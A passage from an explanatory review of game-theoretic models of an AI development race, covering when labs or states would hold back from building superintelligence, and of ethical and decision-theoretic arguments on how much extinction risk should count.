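| Contest and ignored danger | 3 × (0.25 + 2.5) = 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Ignored danger only | 3 × 0.25 = 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

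If Gan removes the contest first, the probability falls from 75% to 12%, so the contest seems to explain 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91% of the difference. If the labs first start to count all the danger they cause, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for the remaining 27 points, or 39%. The order matters because the two effects multiply. Ignoring two-thirds of the damage triples the effect of the prize, so removing either one also removes much of the other's effect. Averaged over the two orders, the contest's share of the difference is 65%.

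Even that average depends on the assumed danger. When Gan ran the model with a 25% probability of catastrophe if the labs race, the contest explained 69% of the difference if removed first and 20% if removed second. The average is 44%, so the ignored danger becomes the larger part. These figures are also partly circular, because the contest's share is whatever discounting and ignored danger could not explain. Gan had no measurement of how much a head start is worth, and chose the value that would make racing labs spend the assumed 50% on capability research.

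### Restraint, rivals, publication and audits

If one lab adopts the common rule's research share on its own, its two rivals cut their shares only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. A lab that cuts its research share to 10% does little better, achieving 30% of the reduction that would follow if all three made the same cut. If the prize were smaller, the rivals would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

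In Gan's model, more labs make the race faster. With two labs, the probability of catastrophe is 53% and the takeoff lasts almost 28 months. With four or five, each lab devotes as much computing power as it can to capability research, the takeoff lasts less than 15 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 81%. These figures are for the case where extra labs add no danger by themselves. If each new lab does bring its own hazard, the labs may slow down in response, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover up to five labs.

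Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* through a different mechanism. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. They also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical threshold. Above it, firms race even though each can expect to be worse off if it succeeds, much like the players in a prisoner's dilemma.

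Gan's most surprising result is that the labs slow down to the pace of the common rule, without being ordered to, if every lab immediately publishes all its findings about capability. No lab can then get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each lab's research also advances all three labs at once, so a lab no longer gains from adding danger to speed up its own arrival.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, two equally capable teams that know they are equal take no precautions at all. The result differs from Gan's because those teams can still get ahead by cutting corners, while Gan's teams arrive together whatever they do. Publication therefore helps only if it removes every way of gaining a lead, and Gan accepts that real releases do not. They come late, labs keep some of their research private, and foreign rivals can read what the labs publish. A lab close to a breakthrough would also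 have an obvious reason to keep it secret.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before by speeding up. The accord could still reduce the risk by making labs do more safety work. If every lab raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. A common rule with the same safety share would lower it to 4.1%.

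Part of the benefit is lost because safer labs race harder. In the 25% case, they put all their remaining computing power into capability research and leave none for customers, which real companies would be unlikely to do. Gan also tried making safety research a quarter more productive. If the labs kept the same speed, the probability would drop to 63%, but they speed up, so it drops only to 66%. Stafford and colleagues described the same reaction, although in their model it can outweigh the improvement. Gan judges the accord by its effect on speed and does not assess how well the auditors would do their work.

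### Where Gan's calibration breaks down

If the takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, no value for the head start makes 50% research an equilibrium. This is a serious limitation, because Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the length of this takeoff range from 9 to 18 months. With the head start at its original value and a takeoff of 9 or 12 months, labs race at the maximum research share, so the limitation does not imply that they would be more careful in a short takeoff.

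The calibration also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because discounting and ignored danger are then enough to push labs past 50% research without the prize. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%. Those answers are not directly comparable, since they do not assume a takeoff at full speed, but someone who put the full-speed risk in that range could not use Gan's split.

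The case for delay depends on how much safety research achieves. Gan set the productivity of this research by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The 40% is another judgement by the AI Futures Project, which had applied it to a system of government risk limits, not a pause. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong the exposure to danger, and labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

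### Directions and sizes

These models are most useful for showing how one thing leads to another. They explain why a competitor that wants to survive might still cut corners, and why a rule that binds everyone achieves more than the same restraint by one lab. Such conclusions can hold across a wide range of assumed values, although the sizes of the effects vary. In the cases Gan plots, removing the contest first closes between 69% and 96% of the gap between racing and the common rule, but the share drops to 35% if the assumed probability of catastrophe at full speed is 15%. Other conclusions hold only under certain conditions. Openness, a close race or a safer technology can each raise or lower the risk, and the models show which features of a real race to check to tell whether the risk rises or falls.

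These models cannot show how large the risk is or how much a policy would reduce it. Gan's model gives a 75% probability of catastrophe under racing, but this would fall to 49% if a head start were worth half as much as Gan assumes and rise to 81% if it were worth twice as much. Economists might eventually estimate the value of a head start from how customers move between AI companies after a new release, but they have no comparable way to measure how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

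## Mathematical models of whether a larger catastrophe stops a race

Recent models appear to contradict one another on whether a large enough potential catastrophe would stop developers from racing. In some, two rivals can both hold back once the danger outweighs the prize, but in another, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect whether they race.

### RAND's two-country game

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries that each choose once between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Accelerating takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI. It receives *A*, and the other receives *B*, the benefit of adopting AGI that its rival developed. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes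 first with probability *x*, which is below one half.

Both countries lose an amount *c* if either accelerates, whichever wins. This amount covers harm from misuse, conflict between great powers and loss of control. It is easiest to read as an expected loss, so a 10% chance of losing 30 counts the same as a certain loss of 3.

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3. A country that accelerates alone can expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2, or 7.6, minus *c*. Its slower rival can expect 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2, or 4.4, also minus *c*. Each country can expect 6 if neither accelerates, and 6 minus *c* if both do.

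| Outcome for one country | Expected payoff | If *c* = 1 | If *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It races alone | 7.6 − *c* | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Both race | 6 − *c* | 5 | 3 |
| It holds back alone | 4.4 − *c* | 3.4 | 1.4 |

When *c* is 1, racing is better whether the rival holds back (6.6 against 6) or races (5 against 3.4), so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 3, holding back is better if the rival holds back (6 against 4.6), and racing is better if the rival races (3 against 1.4), so it is a coordination game. The game becomes a coordination game when *c* exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), a country's gain from racing, ignoring the danger, which here is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6.

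To stop a race, a catastrophe therefore has to be large compared with the difference between winning and losing. If a government thought that coming second would itself be a disaster, *B* might be −90. The gain from racing would then be 0.2 × 100, or 20, and even a shared loss of 15 would leave the two countries in a prisoner's dilemma.

Cooperation also depends on the danger in another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026). The paper starts with a single game between the United States and China that ends in mutual sabotage. Destabilising new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes all make the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds existential and systemic risks that build up over time.

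### Choosing again before AGI arrives

Abraham and colleagues are more hopeful about repetition. In a second version of their game, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round and AI brings in no money before then, the countries keep a truce under which each will race permanently once it sees the other race.

A country that breaks this truce gets the extra 1.6 only if AGI arrives before its rival reacts. If the rival reacts after one round, the average gain is 0.16, while the race that follows lowers the country's payoff by *c*. The truce holds even with *c* at 1, although the same figures gave a prisoner's dilemma when the countries chose only once. But if the rival took ten rounds to notice, AGI would have a 65% chance of arriving first. The average gain from cheating would then be about 1.04, slightly more than the loss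 of 1, and the truce would fail. For this reason, Abraham and colleagues stress verification.

Income from AI earned before AGI can also make racing the better choice. Suppose *c* is 3 and each country has to keep the same pace until AGI arrives. Without this income, holding back against a restrained rival is worth 1.4 more than racing. On average, nine rounds pass without AGI, so racing becomes better if it brings in an extra 0.16 or more in each of them. If the chance of AGI is only 1% per round, 99 rounds pass on average, and an extra 0.014 or so per round is enough. The further away AGI seems, the less extra income per round is needed to outweigh a danger that comes only at the end.

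### When holding back means not building

In RAND's game, somebody develops AGI even if both countries hold back. Suppose instead that holding back means not building superintelligence, and that nothing changes if both sides hold back. A side that builds alone has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in which everyone loses *D*. Otherwise, that side wins a prize worth *W*.

If a rival holds back, holding back too is the better choice when *pD* > (1 − *p*)*W*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50% if the catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Someone who considers extinction far worse than victory is good can therefore favour mutual restraint even when the risk is fairly low.

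This threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because nobody loses if both sides hold back. But the worse losing would be, the more confident each side must be that the other will hold back before it does so itself. Suppose *p* is 20%, *W* is 1, *D* is 9, and two racers are equally likely to win. If the loser's payoff from a rival's safe victory is −1, a side should hold back when it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to do the same. If that payoff is −10, the figure rises to 81%.

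### Four possible worlds

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while one that pauses and wins has no such risk. A safe victory is worth 1, and each state loses *C* if either loses control. In the main version, a state gets 0 if its rival wins safely.

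A state that "pauses" can still win, so it is closer to a state that develops AI as carefully as possible. If two evenly matched states make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one pauses while the other races, the pausing state wins 18% of the time. Since those victories are safe, the overall risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to 12.3%.

With evenly matched states, Roussel and colleagues' formulas produce three of their four "worlds". In Preemption, where *C* is below about 1.6, both states race. In Trust, where *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states play a coordination game in which each does what it expects the other to do. In Safe Harmony, where *C* is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does, because even a small reduction in the risk is worth more than a better chance of winning.

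The fourth world, Subversion, requires one state to be well ahead. In this world, a catastrophe large enough to make the leader pause may not stop the laggard. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. The leader then pauses once *C* is above about 1.4, regardless of what the laggard does. But racing against a pausing leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, so the laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6.

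The table gives the lowest value of *C* at which one of two evenly matched states would pause. Each row after the first changes one assumption.

| Assumption | If the rival also pauses | Even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| More uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The loser of a safe race gets 0.3 instead of 0 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| A racing state has a 5% risk instead of 15% | 2.9 | 5.2 |

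In the last row, a lower risk makes a state more willing to pause against a racing rival. This happens because, in this model, a state gains speed in proportion to the safety it gives up. A state that gives up only 5% of its safety gains less speed, so its rival loses less by pausing.

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, but none of the surveys covered the risk from a state that races. They note that median forecasts of extinction are often about 5%, and chose a higher figure to include other outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. In one set of answers, 38% to 51% of researchers put the chance of disasters on that scale at 10% or more. Roussel and colleagues also assume that careful development carries no risk, which matters at least as much as the 15% figure. If a pausing state could also lose control of its AI, pausing would prevent less harm,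 and *C* would need to be higher.

### Why the catastrophe can cancel out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about deterrence. Two rivals are close to deploying AGI, and whoever deploys first pays a cost *I*. With probability π, the AGI is aligned and the leader gains *V*. Otherwise, a catastrophe costs each of them *D*. If the winner takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are:

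- leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same whether a developer leads or follows, so it cancels out when the developer compares the two. Leading is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose *I* is 4, π is 0.8, *V* is 10 and *D* is 40. The leader can expect 8 − 8 − 4, or −4, and the follower can expect −8. If *D* is 400, the leader can expect −76 and the follower −80. Leading is better by 4 in both cases, even though the leader expects a loss.

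Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which a developer would deploy despite an expected loss. In this example it runs from 5 to 15 when *D* is 40, and from 5 to 105 when *D* is 400. A larger catastrophe widens the range because it makes deployment an expected loss at larger prizes without making anyone less likely to deploy.

The size of the catastrophe cancels out completely, but its probability still has some effect on the decision to race, because a misaligned AGI brings the leader no prize. If π, the probability that the AGI is aligned, falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the smallest prize worth racing for rises from 5 to 10.

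Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that doesn't launch a first strike can expect to survive as long as its rival also waits, so waiting is worth about 0. With the same numbers, and π now the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, striking is worthwhile only if the prize is above 15 when *D* is 40, or above 105 when *D* is 400. A larger catastrophe therefore does deter a first strike. But Tan also assumes that the nuclear rival waits if the first state waits, while the AI rival deploys anyway. Much of the contrast comes from that assumption and would disappear if the AI rival were willing to wait too.

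The cancellation also requires both developers to be equally likely to succeed. Suppose a developer thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's has a 70% chance. Deploying first then also prevents a risk increase of ten percentage points, which is worth 4 when *D* is 40 and 40 when *D* is 400. Tan calls this benefit the "saviour premium". It gives the developers who worry most about catastrophe the strongest reason to race, provided they trust their own methods more than their rivals'.

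The same formula also works in reverse. A developer that puts its own chance at 70% and its rival's at 80% would need a prize above 11 to deploy first when *D* is 40, and above 63 when *D* is 400. A larger catastrophe deters this developer even if its rival is certain to deploy. People who run AI companies probably rate their own precautions above their rivals' more often than below them, so in practice the saviour premium may matter more than the cancellation. (Tan looks to liability and prize-sharing to slow the race, since fear of the catastrophe does not.)

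### How both results can hold

RAND's game contains Tan's result as well as the opposite one. The table below uses the same values as before.

| Rival's choice | Payoff from racing | Payoff from holding back | Gain from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | 6 − *c* | 4.4 − *c* | 1.6 |
| Holds back | 7.6 − *c* | 6 | 1.6 − *c* |

If the rival races, a country loses *c* whether or not it races, so *c* cancels out and racing is better by 1.6. If the rival holds back, the country loses *c* only if it races, so a large enough *c* deters it. Tan explains the disagreement in much the same way, saying that Abraham and colleagues model a choice countries make before the race begins, while Tan's own model covers a race already under way, in which a developer takes its rival's acceleration for granted.

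A government is rarely certain what its rival will do. Let *q* again be the probability that the rival holds back. A country that races gains 1.6 whatever its rival does, but causes an extra loss of *c* with probability *q*. It does better by holding back if *qc* is greater than 1.6. This requires *q* to be above 53% when *c* is 3, above 10% when *c* is 16, and above 1% when *c* is 160.

A larger catastrophe therefore makes restraint easier to justify unless the rival is certain to race. This weakens Tan's case considerably, because a developer with even slight doubts that its rival will race has some reason to care about *D*. However, both countries racing remains an equilibrium at any value of *c*, because if each is convinced that the other will race, neither can prevent the catastrophe by holding back alone.

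Having more competitors makes the required confidence harder to reach. If one racer is enough to bring the full danger, *q* becomes the probability that every rival holds back. If five rivals each have an independent 90% chance of holding back, *q* is only 59%.

### Hazard, profits and hidden progress

Companies can change their speed when they see what their rivals are doing. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), a response to Amodei's call for pacing, the economists Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that can do so at any time. Each chooses a speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the more capable company stays at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

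A company's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's capability at a rate β. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g*, the speed of safety research, is 0.5. If both companies race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β, or 1. If both keep to the speed of safety research, their profits grow at *g*(α − β), or 0.5. Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β), or 0.5, to the growth rate.

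A constant hazard reduces expected future profits as much as an equal cut in their growth rate would. Both companies are therefore better off pacing if the hazard is above 0.5. Below 0.5, pacing cannot last, because either company would do better by racing even if the other raced in response.

A company loses more by slowing down if its rival races regardless. Its own growth falls by (1 − *g*)α, or 1, with no offsetting gain, because the rival's capability keeps rising as fast as before. Both companies racing and both companies pacing are therefore equilibria when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1. When the hazard is above 1, a company in the lead does better by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. The leader can reduce the danger alone because the hazard depends on the most capable AI, which belongs to the leader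 until the rival catches up.

At a hazard of 0.9, two companies that start even would value pacing at 0.40 and racing at 0.345, relative to their initial profits. But if a company with a slight lead slowed down while its rival was determined to race, it would get only 0.340, so it would race too. Both companies would prefer the safer outcome, but neither can bring it about alone.

These hazards are extremely high if one unit of time is a year. A hazard of 0.5 means a 39% chance of disaster in the first year, and the companies accept it because racing multiplies their profits by 2.7 every year. If profits responded only a tenth as strongly to capability, the two cutoffs would be 0.05 and 0.1. Faster safety research also lowers the cutoffs, because the companies then give up less by waiting for it. Setting *g* to 0.9 in the original example lowers them to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research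 therefore encourages restraint in this model, unlike in the models where safer technology leads competitors to take more risk.

Restraint can also come too late. If capability is already far above the safe level, the companies remain in danger during a pause until safety research catches up. Even companies willing to pace themselves will then keep racing, because they expect the wait to be too long and dangerous.

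In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies lose only their profits in a disaster. An accident that put both companies out of business but killed nobody would deter them as much as an equally likely extinction. Their result therefore depends on how likely a disaster is, not on how many people it would kill. They add that companies would be more willing to pace themselves if they took some account of the loss to society. The companies in their example would race at a constant hazard of 0.3, but both would prefer to pace if each also counted a loss to others about as large as its own initial value.

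Hidden progress makes pacing harder. If companies can see a rival's model only after a delay, when the rival deploys it, a company can race secretly and build a lead before the other responds. If one unit of time is again a year and the hazard above the safe level is a constant 0.9, pacing can remain an equilibrium with a delay of up to about seven months. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is about one month. These lengths are only illustrative, partly because the example discounts future profits far more steeply than a real company would. Above a hazard of 1, pacing can remain an equilibrium however long the delay, but with even a short delay, both companies racing is also an equilibrium.

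In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, knowledge of capabilities often increased the danger. Teams chose their safety levels once and could use the information only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can use it to respond when a rival speeds up, which discourages rivals from doing so.

### How much danger one side can remove

A company that is sure its rival will race still has a reason to hold back if doing so would make a catastrophe less likely. RAND's game excludes this reason, because one accelerating country is enough to bring the whole cost *c*, even if the careful country wins. Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, assume that a careful winner is safe.

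Putting that assumption into RAND's game changes the result. With *x* at 0.3, the careful country wins 30% of the time against a racing rival, so its expected shared cost is 0.7*c* instead of *c*. Against that rival, holding back is worth 4.4 − 0.7*c* and racing is worth 6 − *c*, so holding back is better when *c* is above about 5.3. At a shared cost of 6, the country would still race under RAND's original assumption, but under the new one it would hold back whatever its rival did.

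Neither assumption fits AI perfectly. If the leading companies are only a few months apart, a company that slows down for long has little chance of building the first superintelligence, which favours RAND's version. But a second reckless company adds another powerful system that people could lose control of, so one company's restraint probably removes some of the danger. One lab's restraint also reduced the danger in Gan's model, partly because its rivals slowed down too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their game would change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one.

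The size of a catastrophe matters to a competitor's decision only to the extent that the decision changes the chance of the catastrophe. Holding back reduces the risk most when a rival will hold back too and each side can verify this, and least when someone else will build the same dangerous system anyway. If a competitor counts extinction as an infinite loss, even a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it by holding back outweighs any finite prize. But by the same reasoning, a developer that thinks its methods are even slightly safer than a determined rival's would race no matter what else it lost by doing so.

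## Ethical and decision-theoretic arguments that extinction is a different kind of risk

In the models, each competitor decides for itself how much a catastrophe matters, and the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits. Philosophers have asked how much extinction ought to matter, and some argue that it would be far worse than any other disaster, even one that killed almost everyone.

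### The argument in steps

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. For extinction, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can repair the damage or compensate the victims.
2. Nobody is left to learn from the disaster, so precautions have to work the first time.
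3. Extinction kills everyone alive and also prevents all later generations from existing.
4. The loss is therefore far larger than in any disaster from which people recover.
5. People should weigh a risk by multiplying its probability by the size of the loss.
6. Even a small reduction in the probability of extinction therefore justifies large sacrifices.

Because extinction is irreversible, people have to control the risk differently. Ordinary risk management works only if somebody survives the first failure. But irreversibility alone does not justify large sacrifices, since every death is irreversible and people still accept a small risk of dying whenever they drive to work.

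Bostrom calls that approach reactive. To prevent extinction, people have to anticipate a danger that has never occurred and pay for protection against it. He thinks few institutions can do this reliably. He also warns that governments could use speculative dangers as an excuse for aggression or for restricting civil liberties, and that clumsy precautions could increase the total risk.

### Parfit's two wars

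The claim about later generations goes back to a comparison in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which Bostrom quotes. Parfit imagined peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

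With today's population of about eight billion, a war that killed 99% would cause 7.92 billion deaths, and killing everyone would add another 80 million. If only deaths count, those last 80 million matter about a hundredth as much as the rest. Parfit thought they mattered more because 80 million survivors could have continued human history. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and he expected the Earth to remain habitable for at least another billion years.

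Bostrom estimates that if a billion people can live on Earth at a time for a billion years, at least 10^16 people (ten million billion) could still be born. Reducing the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average.

Philosophers disagree about whether people who are never born lose anything. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, argues that if everything else is equal, a world with an extra child is neither better nor worse than one without. On this view, the 10^16 future lives in Bostrom's argument don't count towards the loss from extinction. Critics of such views ask why an extra life of constant misery should count against an action if an extra happy life counts for nothing. The size of the loss in Bostrom's argument depends on this unsettled dispute.

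Most people don't share Parfit's ranking at first. Researchers asked members of the British public about a version in which the smaller catastrophe kills 80% of people. Only 23% judged extinction uniquely bad, meaning they thought the difference between this catastrophe and extinction was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and this one, according to the British Psychological Society. That share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. These answers cannot show that Parfit was right, but they suggest that much of the disagreement comes from how people picture the future.

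### Counting only people alive today

Even without counting future generations, a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is alarming, because it means 80 million deaths on average, roughly the death toll of the Second World War.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley base their case on the methods American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. These agencies ask how much people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to reduce their risk by one in 10,000, they would together pay $7 million to save one life on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life.

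Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year American programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. They assume it would cut the chance of a disaster that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation then has four steps:

- Such a disaster would kill at least five in every nine people, so the programme would save at least 181,500 of 330 million Americans on average.
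- At $7 million each, the lowest figure in the US Department of Transportation's range, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit came after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year would reduce it to $646 billion.
- About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, whose share is worth about $517 billion.

The programme therefore passes the test even if later generations are given no weight, and the calculation also leaves out everyone outside the United States. The assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many versions of the world that fit the current evidence. The programme would have to prevent a catastrophe in only one of every thousand versions.

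However, the calculation only partly covers AI. Shulman and Thornley itemise roughly $320 billion in costs, of which about $300 billion is for preventing pandemics and no more than $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. They make a good case for spending more on safety research, but slowing AI down would be a different and much more expensive policy.

Other reasons to prevent extinction do not depend on adding up lives. The philosopher Robert Adams saw humanity's future as a shared project that includes the search for knowledge, the hope of a more just society and the lives of people's grandchildren. On this view, ending that project would be a loss even if unborn people have no claim to exist. Bostrom, who quotes Adams, adds that people may have a duty to preserve what their ancestors passed on to them. Such views can explain why extinction would be worse than the same number of deaths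 spread over many separate disasters, but they do not quantify how much worse.

### When the worst outcomes dominate the average

These calculations multiply a probability by a loss, whether or not they count future generations. The climate economist Martin Weitzman found that this method can fail when the possible losses have no clear limit.

Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much people should give up today for one extra guaranteed unit of future consumption. The unit is worth more if people turn out to be poor. Under a common assumption about attitudes to risk, its value quadruples each time consumption halves.

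If each further halving is a tenth as likely as the one before, it adds 4 × 0.1, or 0.4, times as much to the average as the previous halving did, so the additions shrink and the total is finite. If each further halving is half as likely, the additions double every time and the total has no limit.

If researchers know the spread of a bell curve, the probability of extreme outcomes falls fast enough to keep the total finite. But they usually have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. This gives a different curve, the Student-t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has a "fat tail", meaning extreme outcomes are much more likely. Far enough along the tail, each further halving is almost as likely as the one before. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it thin enough to prevent an infinite total. Weitzman called his general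 result the dismal theorem.

Limiting the loss makes the result finite, but the result then depends on where the limit is set. Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption based on how much people value survival. If they value it at 100 times their annual consumption, the minimum is about 1% of today's level, and if they value it at 1,000 times, it is about 0.1%. In the example where the additions double, moving from the first value to the second makes the result about ten times as large. Nobody knows what value to put on the survival of civilisation.

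The economist William Nordhaus (2010) objected that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which concern both the structure of the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. Weitzman (2011) answered critics by saying that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its particulars. The theorem's main lesson for AI is that an analyst who leaves out the worst outcomes because they are unlikely or hard to price may be leaving out most of the expected loss. It does not prove that extinction is infinitely bad.

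### Precaution without probabilities

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) argues that when a catastrophe is possible, it makes sense for officials to take precautions against the worst case. One reason is that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a huge loss. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, though it may sound negligible. Politicians also tend to delay, because precautions cost money now and the benefits may come long after they have left office.

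Sunstein also distinguishes risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not. Suppose a regulator has no idea how likely a technology is to go wrong. Allowing it will lead to either a gain of 100 or a loss of 1,000, while restricting it will lead to a gain of 20 or a loss of 10. Under the maximin rule, the regulator chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, which here is restriction, because a loss of 10 is better than a loss of 1,000. A Lawfare article uses this reasoning to defend regulating AI before anyone can quantify its risks.

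But maximin would recommend the same choice if the possible gain were a million instead of 100. Sunstein's later article, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, finds serious problems with the rule when eliminating the worst case would be very costly, would prevent large benefits or would create uncertain risks of its own. In a race, a rival might build the dangerous system anyway, so restriction and building could both end in a loss of 1,000, and maximin would no longer favour restriction.

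Bostrom rejects maximin because some risk of extinction will always remain, so anyone following the rule would have to act as if extinction were near and enjoy themselves while they could. He proposes "maxipok" instead, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. He offers it only as a rule of thumb for people who want to help humanity as a whole, since there are other moral aims besides preventing such catastrophes.

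### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Critics object that multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes leads to absurd choices. Bostrom's larger estimate of how many lives the future could hold, which includes minds running on computers throughout the reachable universe, is 10^52. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, a one in 10^40 chance of preventing extinction would be worth ten billion lives on average. A government that always chose the option with the highest average would have to take this chance over saving a billion people for certain. Philosophers call such a conclusion fanatical. Bostrom accepts that extremely small chances are an unresolved problem for theories that add up value in this way.

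Those who worry about AI reply that the risk is not tiny. Toby Ord, whose estimate Shulman and Thornley use, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at 10%. One company or official may be able to change that chance only slightly, but agencies routinely pay to reduce people's risk of dying by one in 10,000.

Counting only people alive today also avoids the absurd conclusion, because the loss is then at most eight billion lives, and a one in 10^40 chance of preventing it is worth almost nothing. The objection is therefore serious for arguments that rely on astronomical numbers, but it barely affects Shulman and Thornley's. They make a similar objection, that a government acting on the astronomical numbers would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for minuscule reductions in risk, perhaps by cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground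 colonies, and that voters would not accept this.

### Probabilities that nobody can measure

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the probability estimates themselves. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they point out that a car insurer can estimate the chance of a crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor a precise theory, whereas the physicists who built the atomic bomb could use known physics to calculate whether it might ignite the atmosphere. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see the published estimates as personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

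Bostrom replies that a risk can matter even if nobody can measure it. A person who cannot tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion has a good reason to stay out. Reassuring calculations can also be wrong. An analysis might put a risk at one in a billion, but if one in a thousand such analyses contains a serious mistake, and the risk in those cases is 1%, the overall risk is about one in 100,000. Shulman and Thornley add that near misses, statistical models and trends in technology provide some evidence about the size of a risk, and that it is often enough to know that the risk is above some low value.

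This is a good reply to anyone who treats an unknown probability as zero, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not. They also doubt that anyone can calculate the effects of the policies. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies, for example, might make society more fragile by leaving it dependent on them. They prefer measures that would help under many different assumptions, such as stronger defences against cyberattacks. Their objection is strongest against using an estimate to justify a large sacrifice. Published estimates run from 0% to over 95%, so one can defend almost any policy by choosing a figure from that range.

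### Thorstad on high risks and short futures

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that prevention can be worth less when the risk is higher, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023). This seems counterintuitive, but a simple calculation shows how it can happen.

Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of dying out in every century. It will then survive four more centuries on average, and cutting this century's risk to 19% adds 0.05 centuries to that average. If the risk is only 1% in every century, humanity will survive 99 more centuries on average, and removing this century's risk adds one full century. The same cut of one percentage point therefore adds 20 times as much time in the safer world, because humanity is less likely to die out soon after surviving this century.

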